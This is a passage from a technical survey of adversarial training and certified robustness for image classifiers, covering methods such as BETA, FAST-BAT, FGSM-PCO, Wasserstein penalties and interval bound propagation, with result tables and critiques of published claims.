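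Learnable boundary guidance trains the ordinary network at the same time as the robust one. It pulls the robust network's scores on attacked images towards the ordinary network's scores on the clean versions, so the robust network learns some of the ordinary network's more accurate decision boundary.

### A quadratic upper bound

You and Lee derived a combined loss from the shape of the cross-entropy. Let z be the model's scores on the clean input, before their conversion to probabilities, and z′ the scores on the perturbed input. As a function of the scores, the cross-entropy has a gradient of p(x) minus the one-hot label (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), and its curvature never exceeds 1/2. Taylor's theorem then gives

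L(z′) ≤ L(z) + (z′ − z) · ∇L(z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖²

The right-hand side replaces the adversarial loss. Its first term is the clean loss. The second measures how far the perturbation moves the scores in a harmful direction, and the third penalises any change in the scores, much like the consistency penalties that some single-step methods use against collapse.

If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, as before, and the scores sum to zero, z is (0.693, −0.693) and z′ is (0.203, −0.203). The three terms are 0.223, 0.196 and 0.120, so the bound is 0.540, slightly above the exact loss of 0.511. If the perturbed probability falls to 0.01, the bound is 5.89 and the exact loss is 4.61.

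This is an upper bound on the loss at the perturbation the attack found. It does not bound the loss at perturbations the attack missed, so the method still depends on the strength of the attack.

You and Lee tested two versions. The static version uses the bound throughout training, and the decreasing version shifts gradually from the bound to the adversarial loss. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack were:

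| Training attack | Original loss | Static bound | Decreasing bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 81.5% / 48.3% | 80.2% / 49.9% | 82.8% / 49.0% |
| N-FGSM | 81.2% / 45.2% | 80.8% / 47.0% | 80.8% / 46.6% |
| Free | 76.0% / 41.4% | 73.0% / 42.8% | 76.1% / 41.6% |
| FGSM-PGI | 81.5% / 48.4% | 80.5% / 48.4% | 81.6% / 48.6% |
| FGSM from a random start | 84.3% / 43.3% | 71.1% / 38.5% | 72.9% / 39.3% |

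You and Lee state that robustness improved for every method except FGSM from a random start, but FGSM-PGI's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.41% to 48.35% with the static bound. They attribute the failure with random-start FGSM to the bound smoothing the loss around misleading adversarial examples. An early collapse would also fit the numbers, because they kept the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on validation images, and a checkpoint from before an early collapse would have low clean accuracy too.

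Other results also suggest caution about the static bound. Plain N-FGSM reached 45.2% in the main comparison but 49.0% in a second experiment on the same dataset, network and ε. This 3.8-point difference is larger than the gain of about 2 points from the static bound in each experiment. TRADES reached 82.1% clean accuracy and 50.2% under AutoAttack, both higher than PGD training with the static bound, though it took about a third longer to train.

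The gains shrank as ε grew. With PGD and the static bound, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 2.1 points at 4/255 and by 0.7 points at 16/255. This is what You and Lee expected, because larger changes in the scores make the bound looser.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

One side of this dispute argues that low natural error and low robust error can conflict, and relies on constructed examples. Tsipras and colleagues gave one in 2019. In another, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues, the inputs fill the interval from 0 to 1 and the label changes every ε. A classifier that follows the labels has a natural error of 0% and a robust error of 100%, while one that always gives the same answer has 50% for both. No amount of data or computation would remove the conflict, because the classes are too close together.

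By contrast, *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) cites two results from 2020. Yang and colleagues showed that the classes in standard image datasets are separated, and Raghunathan and colleagues showed that infinite data could eliminate the trade-off.

If examples of different classes always lie more than 2ε apart, a classifier can give each input the class of its nearest example. A perturbed example stays within ε of its original and more than ε from every example of another class, so this classifier makes no natural or robust errors on those examples. In the two-point example, the distance was 1 and 2ε was 1.2, so the conflict was unavoidable. Separation guarantees that such a classifier exists, but a network may still be unable to learn one from 50,000 images that also works on new ones.

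Experiments with more data support the second side. Carmon and colleagues used an ordinarily trained network to label additional images and then trained on all of them with the TRADES loss. Wang and colleagues report the following results on CIFAR-10:

| Additional images | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 84.2% | 56.4% |
| 100,000 | Wide ResNet-34-8 | 88.2% | 59.6% |
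| 500,000 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The networks and some training settings differ between the rows, so the data may not account for the whole gain. Even so, a fixed trade-off would not allow both accuracies to rise together. Better training can also raise both accuracies. With PGD-10, the decreasing quadratic bound raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.7 points without new images.

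At ε = 8/255, much of the measured loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 seems to come from limited data and imperfect training. But there is still a tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy with 500,000 additional images. On the same enlarged dataset, MART reached 65.0% accuracy under PGD-20, 1.9 points more than TRADES, but its clean accuracy was 3.4 points lower.

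## Giving the attacker a different objective from the defender

The combined losses in the previous section change what the defender minimises. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) argues that the attacker's objective also needs to change. The min-max objective is a zero-sum game because both players use the same loss with opposite signs. Robey and colleagues accept the zero-sum game when the loss is the number of errors, but not when cross-entropy replaces it.

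### A higher loss without an error

A count of errors has no useful gradient, so training uses a surrogate such as cross-entropy. Cross-entropy divided by log 2 is never below the error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The defender can therefore limit the error by minimising this upper bound. Maximising it may not help the attacker, because the bound can rise while the error stays at 0.

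Suppose the allowed set of a three-class model contains these two points:

| Point | Correct class | Second class | Third class | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.916 | Right |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.799 | Wrong |

An attacker that maximises cross-entropy chooses A and misses the adversarial example at B.

Robey and colleagues show that this can happen even with a linear model and an exact attack. Their model gives an input (x₁, x₂) the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁ for its three classes. At (0, −1) the scores are (1, 0, 0), and the first class is correct. If the attacker can move the input a Euclidean distance of at most 0.8, cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where it is 0.97. The scores there are (0.2, 0, 0), so the model still predicts the first class. Moving diagonally to (0.57, −0.43) gives a lower loss of 0.92, but the scores are about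 (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the model predicts the third class.

The attack fails because of the gradient of the cross-entropy, which is a sum over the wrong classes. Each wrong class contributes the direction that favours it over the correct class, weighted by its probability. Here the leftward part of the second class's term cancels the equal rightward part of the third's, so the attack only moves upwards.

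The problem requires at least three classes. With two, cross-entropy rises whenever the wrong class gains on the correct one, so both objectives have the same maximiser. The loss at a correctly classified point can be arbitrarily large, as Robey and colleagues say, only if the number of classes is unlimited. With K classes, a correct prediction has a probability of at least 1/K, so its loss is at most log K, or 2.303 for CIFAR-10. A maximum loss above 2.303 is therefore an error, and a maximum below 0.693 (log 2) means that no error exists. An exact cross-entropy attack can miss an adversarial example only if the maximum lies between these values. Many images may fall in this range for robust networks, because their predictions tend to have low confidence.

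Robey and colleagues also claim that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" of robustness, which is too strong. If the maximum loss is below 0.693, there are still no errors, whichever point the attacker chose. In the example, training lowers the loss at A until B has the higher loss, and the attacker then switches to B. The zero-sum form keeps a guarantee when the attack is exact, but its bound is looser and some updates train on harmless points.

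### The bilevel formulation

The alternative starts from the game in which both players care only about errors. Let z_j be the model's score for class j, and define the margin of a wrong class as

M_j(x) = z_j − z_y

The margin M_j is positive when the wrong class j beats the correct class y, so it has the opposite sign to the margin in earlier sections. Ignoring ties, the model makes an error exactly when at least one M_j is positive. If any allowed perturbation causes an error, so does the one with the largest M_j over all wrong classes. The attacker can therefore maximise the largest M_j, which is continuous, without replacing the error by a bound.

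The defender still needs a surrogate and keeps cross-entropy. This gives a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem that contains another one with its own objective:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x + δ*, y) ], where δ* maximises the largest M_j(x + δ) over j ≠ y and δ in S

The difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the largest margin is log(0.30/0.40) = −0.288 at A and log(0.50/0.45) = 0.105 at B. This attacker therefore chooses B, and the defender then lowers the cross-entropy at B.

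### The BETA algorithm

The largest margin has a kink wherever the leading wrong class changes. Robey and colleagues avoid the kinks by attacking each wrong class separately. Their best targeted attack (BETA) and the training method based on it work as follows:

1. Start one perturbation δ_j for each wrong class j.
2. Take T gradient steps that raise M_j, projecting δ_j back to the allowed set after each step.
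3. Keep the δ_j with the largest margin.
4. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy at that perturbation.

With K classes, this takes about (K − 1)T + 1 forward-backward passes per update. For T = 10, that is 91 passes on CIFAR-10 and 991 on CIFAR-100, and it would be 9,991 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. PGD-10 takes 11 passes per update.

BETA trains on only one of the perturbations it computes. A smoothed version trains on all of them, with weights proportional to exp(μM_j), where M_j is the margin and a larger μ shifts more weight to the perturbation with the largest margin. If two wrong classes have equal margins, their perturbations get equal weight in the update. This partly addresses the problem of tied maximisers in PGD training.

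### Robust overfitting

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested two checkpoints from each run: the one with the best validation result and the last one. The number after BETA is the number of attack steps per class:

| Training | Clean, best | PGD-10, best | PGD-10, last | Auto-PGD, best | Auto-PGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 83.7% | 46.7% | 39.9% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
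| TRADES | 81.6% | 47.9% | 42.3% | 43.3% | 41.3% |
| MART | 78.8% | 49.1% | 41.1% | 45.0% | 42.9% |
| BETA-5 | 87.0% | 44.0% | 43.2% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| BETA-10 | 85.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA-20 | 82.1% | 50.0% | 48.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

The drop in robust accuracy between the two checkpoints is robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described in 2020. Robust test accuracy peaks soon after the learning rate is first cut, then declines as training continues. Against PGD-10, the PGD-trained network lost 6.8 percentage points and the BETA-10 network lost 0.3.

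Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from using the wrong surrogate and that the correct formulation is enough to remove it. But BETA also runs nine attacks per image, while PGD runs one. The comparison does not include PGD with nine restarts or a single attack on the margin, either of which could show whether the objective or the additional search made the difference. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Under Auto-PGD, which is normally the stronger attack, the PGD-trained network lost only 1.7 points, and its last checkpoint did better than under PGD-10.

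For the best checkpoints, the new objective barely improved robustness. BETA-10 and PGD-10 were equally accurate under Auto-PGD, although BETA-10 was 1.7 points better on clean images. BETA-20 led PGD-10 by 0.9 points, but it needs about 16 times as many passes per update. Averaging the weights seems to help far more, without changing the attacker's or the defender's objective. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack for ordinary PGD training and 50.5% with averaged weights.

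### Margin attacks before BETA

Even if the argument about surrogates is right, one could object that attacks had long taken it into account. The Carlini-Wagner attack of 2017 already used differences between scores. Gowal and colleagues found in 2019 that attacking several target classes in turn gives more accurate estimates of robustness. AutoAttack's targeted version of Auto-PGD also attacks several classes in turn, using a rescaled margin. Robey and colleagues credit Gowal and colleagues, but point out that the earlier paper's theory covered only linear functions and that it did not use the attack for training.

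As a test attack, BETA performed almost the same as these earlier methods. Robey and colleagues ran it for 30 steps on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench. The networks' accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher under BETA than under AutoAttack, and BETA was about five times as fast. On every network, targeted Auto-PGD with the same number of steps either matched BETA or reduced accuracy by up to 0.13 points more.

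These results support the claim that a good attack needs few heuristics. BETA used no restarts, and it used RMSprop, a standard optimiser, instead of Auto-PGD's rules for halving the step size. But RMSprop also adapts its step sizes, by scaling each coordinate according to its recent gradients.

The new part is therefore mainly training with a margin attack, and there is little evidence that this helps. Robey and colleagues do not report AutoAttack results for the BETA-trained networks, so the 0.9-point lead under Auto-PGD could shrink or disappear under the full ensemble.

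### The gradient through the attack

BETA training treats δ* as a constant when it updates the weights, as PGD training does. But δ* depends on the weights. By the chain rule, the full derivative of the defender's loss is

dL/dθ = ∇θL + (dδ*/dθ)ᵀ ∇δL

The factor dδ*/dθ, called the implicit gradient, describes how the attacker's solution changes with the weights. Ordinary adversarial training drops the second term.

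Dropping this term is correct if both players share one objective and the attacker solves its problem exactly. In the earlier example L = θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −2 and 2, the best attack at θ = 1 moves with θ, but the slope of L in δ is zero there. At θ = 3 the slope is 1, but the best attack stays at the limit δ = 2 when θ changes slightly. The product of the slope and the movement of δ is therefore zero in both cases. The same holds for every coordinate of an image under an ℓ∞ limit, because a coordinate inside its limits has zero slope and a coordinate pressed against a limit does not move. This also explains why Danskin's theorem can ignore the movement of δ*.

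This reasoning does not apply when the objectives differ. At BETA's solution, the margin has zero slope in the free coordinates, but the cross-entropy usually does not. BETA training therefore omits a term that may be nonzero, so its updates do not exactly follow the gradient of its bilevel objective.

### FAST-BAT

*Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2021) keeps this term, which is difficult to compute for the original attack problem because the implicit gradient may not exist. Implicit-gradient methods need an inner problem with a unique solution, which a non-convex problem generally lacks, according to *A Discretization Approach for Bilevel Optimization with Low-Dimensional and Non-Convex Lower-Level* (Jiang, Tsaknakis et al., 2025). That paper's alternative searches over a finite sample of points, which suits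 only inner problems with few variables. For the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, even a billion sample points would reduce the sampling part of the paper's error bound by less than 1%.

Zhang and colleagues instead simplify the attacker's problem. Their method, fast bilevel adversarial training (FAST-BAT), replaces the loss with its linear approximation at a point z and adds a penalty for moving far from z. With g for the input gradient at z, the attacker maximises

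(δ − z) · g − (λ/2)‖δ − z‖²

The unique solution is δ* = Π(z + g/λ), a single gradient step of size 1/λ without the sign function. The algorithm then updates the weights as follows:

1. Take one gradient step without the sign function to obtain z.
2. Compute g at z and take the step to δ*.
3. Compute the ordinary weight gradient at δ*.
4. For the coordinates of δ* strictly inside their limits, add the implicit term, which depends on how g changes with the weights.

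In the example, if z = 0 and λ = 2, the attacker returns δ = θ/2. At θ = 1, the ordinary weight gradient is 0.5 and the implicit term adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The term is nonzero because δ = 0.5 does not maximise the original loss. If the attacker used the sign of g, a small change in θ would not move δ, so the implicit term would be zero. Zhang and colleagues use this to interpret single-step training with a random start as an approximate solver for a linearised bilevel problem.

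The FAST-BAT paper wrongly states that the limits on δ prevent the term from vanishing even when both players share the same loss. Its own optimality conditions imply that the term does vanish in that case if the inner problem is solved exactly. The term remains in FAST-BAT because of the linearisation.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with others on CIFAR-10, using a PreAct ResNet-18 and 20 epochs. The results are averages over ten runs:

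| Training | Clean, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random start | 82.4% | 41.9% | 44.2% | 12.5% | 7.7 |
| GradAlign | 79.7% | 43.2% | 58.3% | 18.0% | 25.1 |
| FAST-BAT | 80.0% | 45.2% | 68.2% | 18.8% | 20.5 |
| PGD-7 | 81.4% | 47.1% | 61.6% | 23.0% | 121.5 |

FAST-BAT was the most robust of the fast methods at both perturbation limits, and it kept much more clean accuracy than GradAlign at 16/255. PGD-7 was more robust than FAST-BAT but took about six times as long.

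A defender that differentiates through a weak attack can lower its loss by steering the attack to a less harmful point, which would be a form of gradient masking. The results show little sign of this, because accuracy at 8/255 was about 3.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-50 for both FAST-BAT and PGD-7.

It is less clear that the implicit term caused the improvement. Zhang and colleagues give the term a separate learning rate, which reduces it to about 0.5% of its chain-rule value at 8/255 and 1% at 16/255. They varied this rate, but three of the four robust accuracies match those from a test that also changed the attack's step size, so the results may not isolate the rate's effect. The choice of z had a large effect. At 16/255, accuracy under PGD-50 was 27.7% with the default z, 21.3% with random noise and 19.4% with a signed gradient step. GradAlign reached 26.0%, so FAST-BAT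 loses its lead with either of the other two choices of z.

### FGSM-PCO

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, also describe their method, FGSM-PCO, in bilevel terms, but the problem they write down is the ordinary min-max objective. The method aims to prevent catastrophic overfitting by mixing each image's adversarial example from the previous epoch, x_old, with a new one. With their settings, the mixture simplifies to

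x_train = x_old + 2(1 − p) · ε · s

Here s is the sign of the input gradient at x_old, and p is the probability of the correct class after a normal FGSM step from there. If the step works and p is 0.3, the network trains on the example reached by a step of 1.4ε. If FGSM has stopped working and p is 0.95, the step shrinks to 0.1ε and the network trains on an example almost identical to x_old. A further penalty is meant to keep the predictions consistent before and after mixing.

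In ten runs with a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, FGSM-PCO never collapsed, while the related FGSM-MEP collapsed in six and GradAlign in nine. Switching to FGSM-PCO also restored robustness in runs that had collapsed under other methods. On CIFAR-10, training with FGSM-PCO took 60 minutes, compared with 199 for PGD training. Its accuracy was 3.1 points higher than PGD training's under the PGD-10 attack but lower under AutoAttack (48.0% against 48.8%).

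Pan and Yao measured a similar 48.5% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, their FGSM-PCO network reached 59.7% clean accuracy but only 11.2% under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues had reported 35.0% clean accuracy and 18.2% under the weaker PGD-10 attack, so the method's balance between clean and robust accuracy seems to depend heavily on the training settings.

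## Replacing the inner problem with one that can be solved or bounded

FAST-BAT makes the attacker's problem solvable by treating the loss as linear near one point. Other methods keep the loss but replace the set of allowed perturbations with a short list of attacks, the hard limit on δ with a penalty, or the maximum with an upper bound. These changes allow proofs that PGD training lacks, but the proofs apply to the substitute problem, whose value can be far from the original maximum.

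### A finite list of attacks

*Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* (Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) builds ten candidates for each MNIST image, one per class. The attack for class j takes ten gradient steps to raise z_j − z_y, the score of class j minus the score of the correct class y. For j = y this difference is always zero, so the candidate is the clean image. BETA later trained on the same kind of targeted attacks, but it selects the candidate with the largest margin instead of the one with the highest loss.

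With Lⱼ for the loss at candidate j, the inner problem is now

max(L₀, …, L₉) = max over t of Σ tⱼLⱼ, where every tⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ tⱼ = 1

The two sides are equal because a weighted average never exceeds its largest term, and it equals that term when the term gets the whole share. The right-hand side is linear in the shares t, and therefore concave, so the inner problem changes from a non-concave search over 784 pixel values to a concave one over ten shares.

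The optimal shares still jump whenever a different candidate becomes the best. To prevent this, the method subtracts (λ/2)‖t − t̄‖² from the inner objective, where t̄ is a fixed set of shares. This makes the inner problem strongly concave, so it has one solution, which changes gradually with the network's weights, and Danskin's theorem gives the gradient.

In the example of tied perturbations from the section on PGD training, perturbation A has the loss 1 + 3θ₁ + θ₂, B has the loss 1 − θ₁ + θ₂, and θ₁ and θ₂ both start at 0. With λ = 1 and t̄ = (1/2, 1/2), the best share for A is 1/2 + (L_A − L_B)/2. At a learning rate of 0.1, this share falls from 0.5 to 0.3, 0.26 and then 0.252, approaching 1/4, which is A's share in the mixture that DDi finds by solving a separate problem. The worst-case loss stays at 1 after the first step, falls to 0.92 and 0.824 over the next two, and then falls by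 about 0.1 per step. The penalty keeps B's loss about 0.5 above A's. A smaller λ narrows this gap but makes the shares more sensitive to differences in loss, and below λ = 0.4 they oscillate at the same learning rate.

For smooth objectives that are concave in the attacker's variables, Nouiehed and colleagues prove that repeatedly alternating several ascent steps on t with one descent step on θ reaches an approximate first-order Nash equilibrium. At such a point, neither player can improve its result at a rate above a tolerance e by a small move. Since the objective is linear in t, the attacker's shares are also nearly optimal for the list. The number of gradient evaluations grows roughly as e^−3.5, so a tolerance ten times smaller requires about 3,000 times as many. They also prove a faster rate, roughly e^−2, for some non-concave problems, but only if the attacker's variables are unconstrained,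 which excludes bounded perturbations.

The theorem does not cover their own MNIST experiment. ReLU units and the projection make the objective non-smooth, and they left out the penalty because the best λ was almost zero. They acknowledge both points. The accuracies were:

| Training | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.4 | PGD-40, ε = 0.2 | PGD-40, ε = 0.3 | PGD-40, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.35 | 98.6% | 89.8% | 94.6% | 91.4% | 78.7% |
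| TRADES, ε = 0.35 | 97.4% | 79.0% | 94.4% | 92.7% | 85.7% |
| TRADES, ε = 0.40 | 97.2% | 96.1% | 95.0% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| List of ten, ε = 0.40 | 98.2% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.2% | 94.2% |

The paper reports a lead of up to about 15 percentage points, but that comes from testing networks at ε = 0.4 after training them at 0.35. Against TRADES trained with the same limit, the lead under PGD-40 is 0.1 to 1.0 points, and clean accuracy is 1.0 point higher. The test attack was also weak, since a single FGSM step caused more errors at ε = 0.4 than forty PGD steps did on the TRADES network trained at 0.35. The method needs 90 attack passes per image, compared with 10 for PGD-10, and the experiment has no PGD baseline with the same number of passes.

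The penalty did help in a problem where the list is complete, classifying three types of clothing while minimising the highest of the three class losses. Over 50 runs with minibatches, average accuracy on the worst class was 68.3% with ordinary training, 71.2% with the min-max objective and 73.4% with the penalty added.

### Several threat models at once

A list can also combine attacks from different threat models. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* trains CIFAR-10 networks against an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03, a Euclidean limit of 0.5 and an ℓ1 limit of 12, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Each limit allows changes that another forbids. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 0.03 meets the ℓ∞ limit but exceeds the other two, with a Euclidean norm of 1.66 and an ℓ1 norm of 92, while changing a single value by 0.5 exceeds only the ℓ∞ limit.

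Earlier work by Tramèr and Boneh ran a separate PGD attack for each threat model, then trained either on the attack with the highest loss or on all of them. Multi steepest descent (MSD) instead chooses among the threat models at every step:

1. Compute the input gradient at the current δ.
2. For each threat model, take the step that suits its norm and project the result onto its allowed set.
3. Keep whichever result has the highest loss, and repeat.

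An MSD attack can begin with small changes to many pixels and continue with large changes to a few. Each step computes one gradient and evaluates the loss once per threat model, so MSD uses fewer backward passes than three separate attacks. Models trained with MSD withstood all three kinds of attack on 47.0% of CIFAR-10 inputs, compared with 40.6% for the simpler combinations. On MNIST, with limits of 0.3, 2.0 and 10, the figure was 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for the best earlier method.

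Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, apply the shares to threat models. With K threat models and losses F₁ to F_K, the attacker maximises

Σ wᵢFᵢ − (γ/2)‖w − 1/K‖²

If the losses are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6, setting γ = 1 gives the shares 0.63, 0.33 and 0.03. Setting γ = 0.1 puts all the weight on the largest loss, and γ = 10 gives nearly equal shares. Raising γ therefore moves training from the worst case toward the average. The attack with the largest share is the one the network currently resists least.

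Wang and colleagues prove convergence, with an error of order 1/T after T steps, for a related problem in which the perturbation must fool several fixed models at once and the shares belong to the models. In training, the inner problem includes both the shares and the perturbations, and it is non-concave in the perturbations. The reformulation makes the attacks easy to combine, but each is as hard to solve as before. The next section describes language-model training that reweights adversarial prompts in a similar way.

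### A penalty in place of a hard limit

Sinha and colleagues, in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, let the attacker move an input any distance, but subtract γ times the squared Euclidean distance:

φ(θ, x) = max over v of [ L(θ, v, y) − γ‖v − x‖² ]

The penalty comes from the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. The square of this distance is the smallest average squared distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) explain in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* that this penalty splits the search for the worst distribution into a separate problem for each input.

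By the definition of φ, the loss L(θ, v, y) is at most φ(θ, x) + γ‖v − x‖² for every v. Averaging this bound over the data shows that an attacker who moves the inputs by an average squared distance of at most ρ can cause an average loss of at most E[φ] + γρ. The bound holds even if the attacker moves vulnerable inputs far and leaves others unchanged.

This guarantee requires finding the true maximum, and a large γ makes that easy. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most M per unit of distance. The upward curvature of the loss is then at most M in any direction, and the penalty reduces it by 2γ everywhere. If 2γ is larger than M, the penalized loss is strongly concave, and gradient ascent finds the true maximum.

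The same condition limits how far the attack can go. At the maximiser v*, the gradient of the loss must balance the penalty, so

‖v* − x‖ = ‖∇L(v*)‖/(2γ) < ‖∇L(v*)‖/M

The loss 0.5 + 0.4 sin(πδ), on which FGSM went wrong in an earlier section, has its nearest peak at δ = 0.5, where it equals 0.9. Since M is 0.4π², or about 3.95, and the slope never exceeds 0.4π, any penalty large enough to make the objective strongly concave keeps the attack within 1/π, or about 0.32, of δ = 0. With γ = 2, the attack stops at δ = 0.23, where the loss is 0.77. With γ = 0.1, the penalised loss is highest close to the true peak, but it also has other local maxima. Gradient ascent from δ = −1.2 would reach one near −1.43, where the penalised loss is 0.69, compared with 0.88 at its highest point.

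With γ = 2, φ is 0.659 in this example. If the input moves by 0.1, the guarantee bounds the loss at 0.679, and the actual loss is 0.624. At a distance of 0.5, the bound is 1.159 and the actual loss is 0.9. The guarantee is much weaker when translated to the usual threat model for images. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have a squared length of 3.0, so covering all such perturbations adds 3γ to the bound. With γ = 1, this term alone exceeds 2.30, the loss from giving all ten classes equal probability.

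It is also rarely possible to find a useful M for a deep network. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at its kinks, so no finite M exists. Smooth activation functions avoid the jumps, but simple bounds on M multiply together a factor from each layer, and the resulting γ can be so large that the attack hardly changes the input.

Cheng and colleagues describe the restriction to small perturbations as a limitation of solving the problem separately for each input. They instead update the classifier and the perturbed inputs together, as gradient descent-ascent does. Under several sets of assumptions, they prove convergence to a stationary point for both strong and weak penalties. A weak penalty allows larger perturbations, but the stationary point may then be only a local solution rather than the global maximum. They also train a network to reproduce the perturbations, so that it can perturb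 test images without a new search.

### Interval bounds

Attacks give a lower bound on the inner maximum. Certified training minimises an upper bound, so a low training loss guarantees a low worst-case loss. This bound covers every perturbation in S, unlike the quadratic bound in the section on combined losses, which covered only the perturbation the attack found.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a range of values through the network in place of a single input. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for a linear layer with weights W and biases b. If the inputs have centres μ and radii r, the outputs have

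centres Wμ + b and radii |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For an increasing activation function such as ReLU, the method applies the function to both ends of each range. The linear classifier with w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1 gets the centre 1.5 and the radius 0.3, so its score lies between 1.2 and 1.8. This agrees exactly with the worst margin from the first section, because |W|r is the term ε‖w‖₁.

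IBP's bounds can become loose when a layer combines several units, because IBP ignores that the units depend on the same input. For example, a small network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, each ReLU output lies between 0 and 0.1. IBP adds the two ranges and gets an upper bound of 0.2, although |x| never exceeds 0.1. Reaching 0.2 would require x to be 0.1 and −0.1 at the same time. Further layers can compound the error.

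To train with these bounds, IBP computes a lower bound m_j on z_y − z_j for each wrong class j, and the verified loss is

log(1 + Σ exp(−m_j))

If every m_j is positive, no perturbation in S can change the prediction. A linear layer needs two matrix products instead of one, so each update takes roughly twice the computation of ordinary training, which is less than even a short PGD attack requires. But the training is delicate. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that the original method by Gowal and colleagues had to raise ε to its final value over hundreds of epochs while gradually shifting from the clean loss to the verified loss. Shi and colleagues later shortened this schedule with batch normalisation, a special initialisation and extra regularisation.

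### Tighter bounds and why they can train worse

A convex relaxation keeps some of the connection between a unit's input and output. If the input u of a ReLU unit lies between −a and c, with a and c positive, the output lies above both 0 and u, and below the straight line

c(u + a)/(a + c)

For |x|, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 0.1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 0.1)/2. Adding the two cancels x and gives a bound of 0.1, which is the true maximum. CROWN carries such straight-line bounds through the whole network. CROWN-IBP saves computation by using intervals for the intermediate layers and straight lines only for the final output.

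Kaulen and colleagues report that methods based on plain intervals currently give the best results, even though interval bounds are looser. CROWN-IBP moves from its tighter bounds to intervals during training.

A plausible reason is that tighter bounds can jump when the weights change slightly. CROWN-type methods usually bound each ReLU from below with a single line. They use the line u if the range of the input u extends further above zero than below it, and the line 0 otherwise. For example, the true minimum of ReLU(u) − 0.8u is 0. When u lies between −0.1 and 0.099, the line 0 gives a lower bound of −0.079, the same as IBP. If the upper end grows to 0.101, the method switches to the line u and its bound jumps to −0.020, while the IBP bound falls slightly to −0.081. The larger range contains the smaller one, so the worst case cannot have improved, even though the CROWN-type bound did. Training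 on such a bound can therefore favour weight changes that do not make the network safer.

Interval bounds grow with the absolute values of the weights, so training lowers the verified loss partly by shrinking weights that ordinary accuracy depends on. Networks trained with interval bound propagation (IBP) are easier to verify than ordinarily trained ones but generally much less accurate on clean images.

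### Mixing bounds with attacks

The best current methods use a loss between the attack's lower bound and the IBP upper bound. Small adversarial bounding regions (SABR), a method by Müller and colleagues, runs PGD and then applies IBP only to a small box around the point PGD finds. In the example of |x|, if the box runs from 0.06 to 0.1, the unit ReLU(−x) is always 0 and the upper bound is 0.1 instead of 0.2. SABR can also multiply the interval bounds by a constant below 1 before each activation, which moves the loss closer to the attack's lower bound.

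MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues, mixes the two losses directly:

α · verified loss + (1 − α) · adversarial loss

For |x|, an even mixture of the two bounds is 0.15. The method becomes adversarial training at α = 0 and pure IBP at α = 1.

Neither loss is a guaranteed upper bound, because SABR's box leaves out most of S and the mixture can lie below the true maximum. The guarantee comes from a separate verifier, run after training, that repeatedly splits the problem into cases until it proves robustness or finds a counterexample. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. It can come close to accuracy under attack, as it did on the MNIST network in the first section. But the verifier often runs out of time on difficult inputs, so certified accuracy can be low either because a network is fragile or because it is hard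 to analyse.

Comparisons between these methods depend on how well each one is tuned. A method with 80% clean and 60% certified accuracy, for example, is neither better nor worse than one with 75% and 63%. Most papers published only one setting for each method. CTBench, a benchmark from 2025, tuned the methods systematically, but often chose settings that raised certified accuracy and markedly lowered clean accuracy.

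Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for each method's Pareto front, the settings at which one accuracy can rise only if the other falls. They tuned all the important parameters together, including the learning rate, the training ε and the strength of the attack, and gave every method the same budget. Complete verification of every setting would have been too slow, so they guided the search with a faster verifier.

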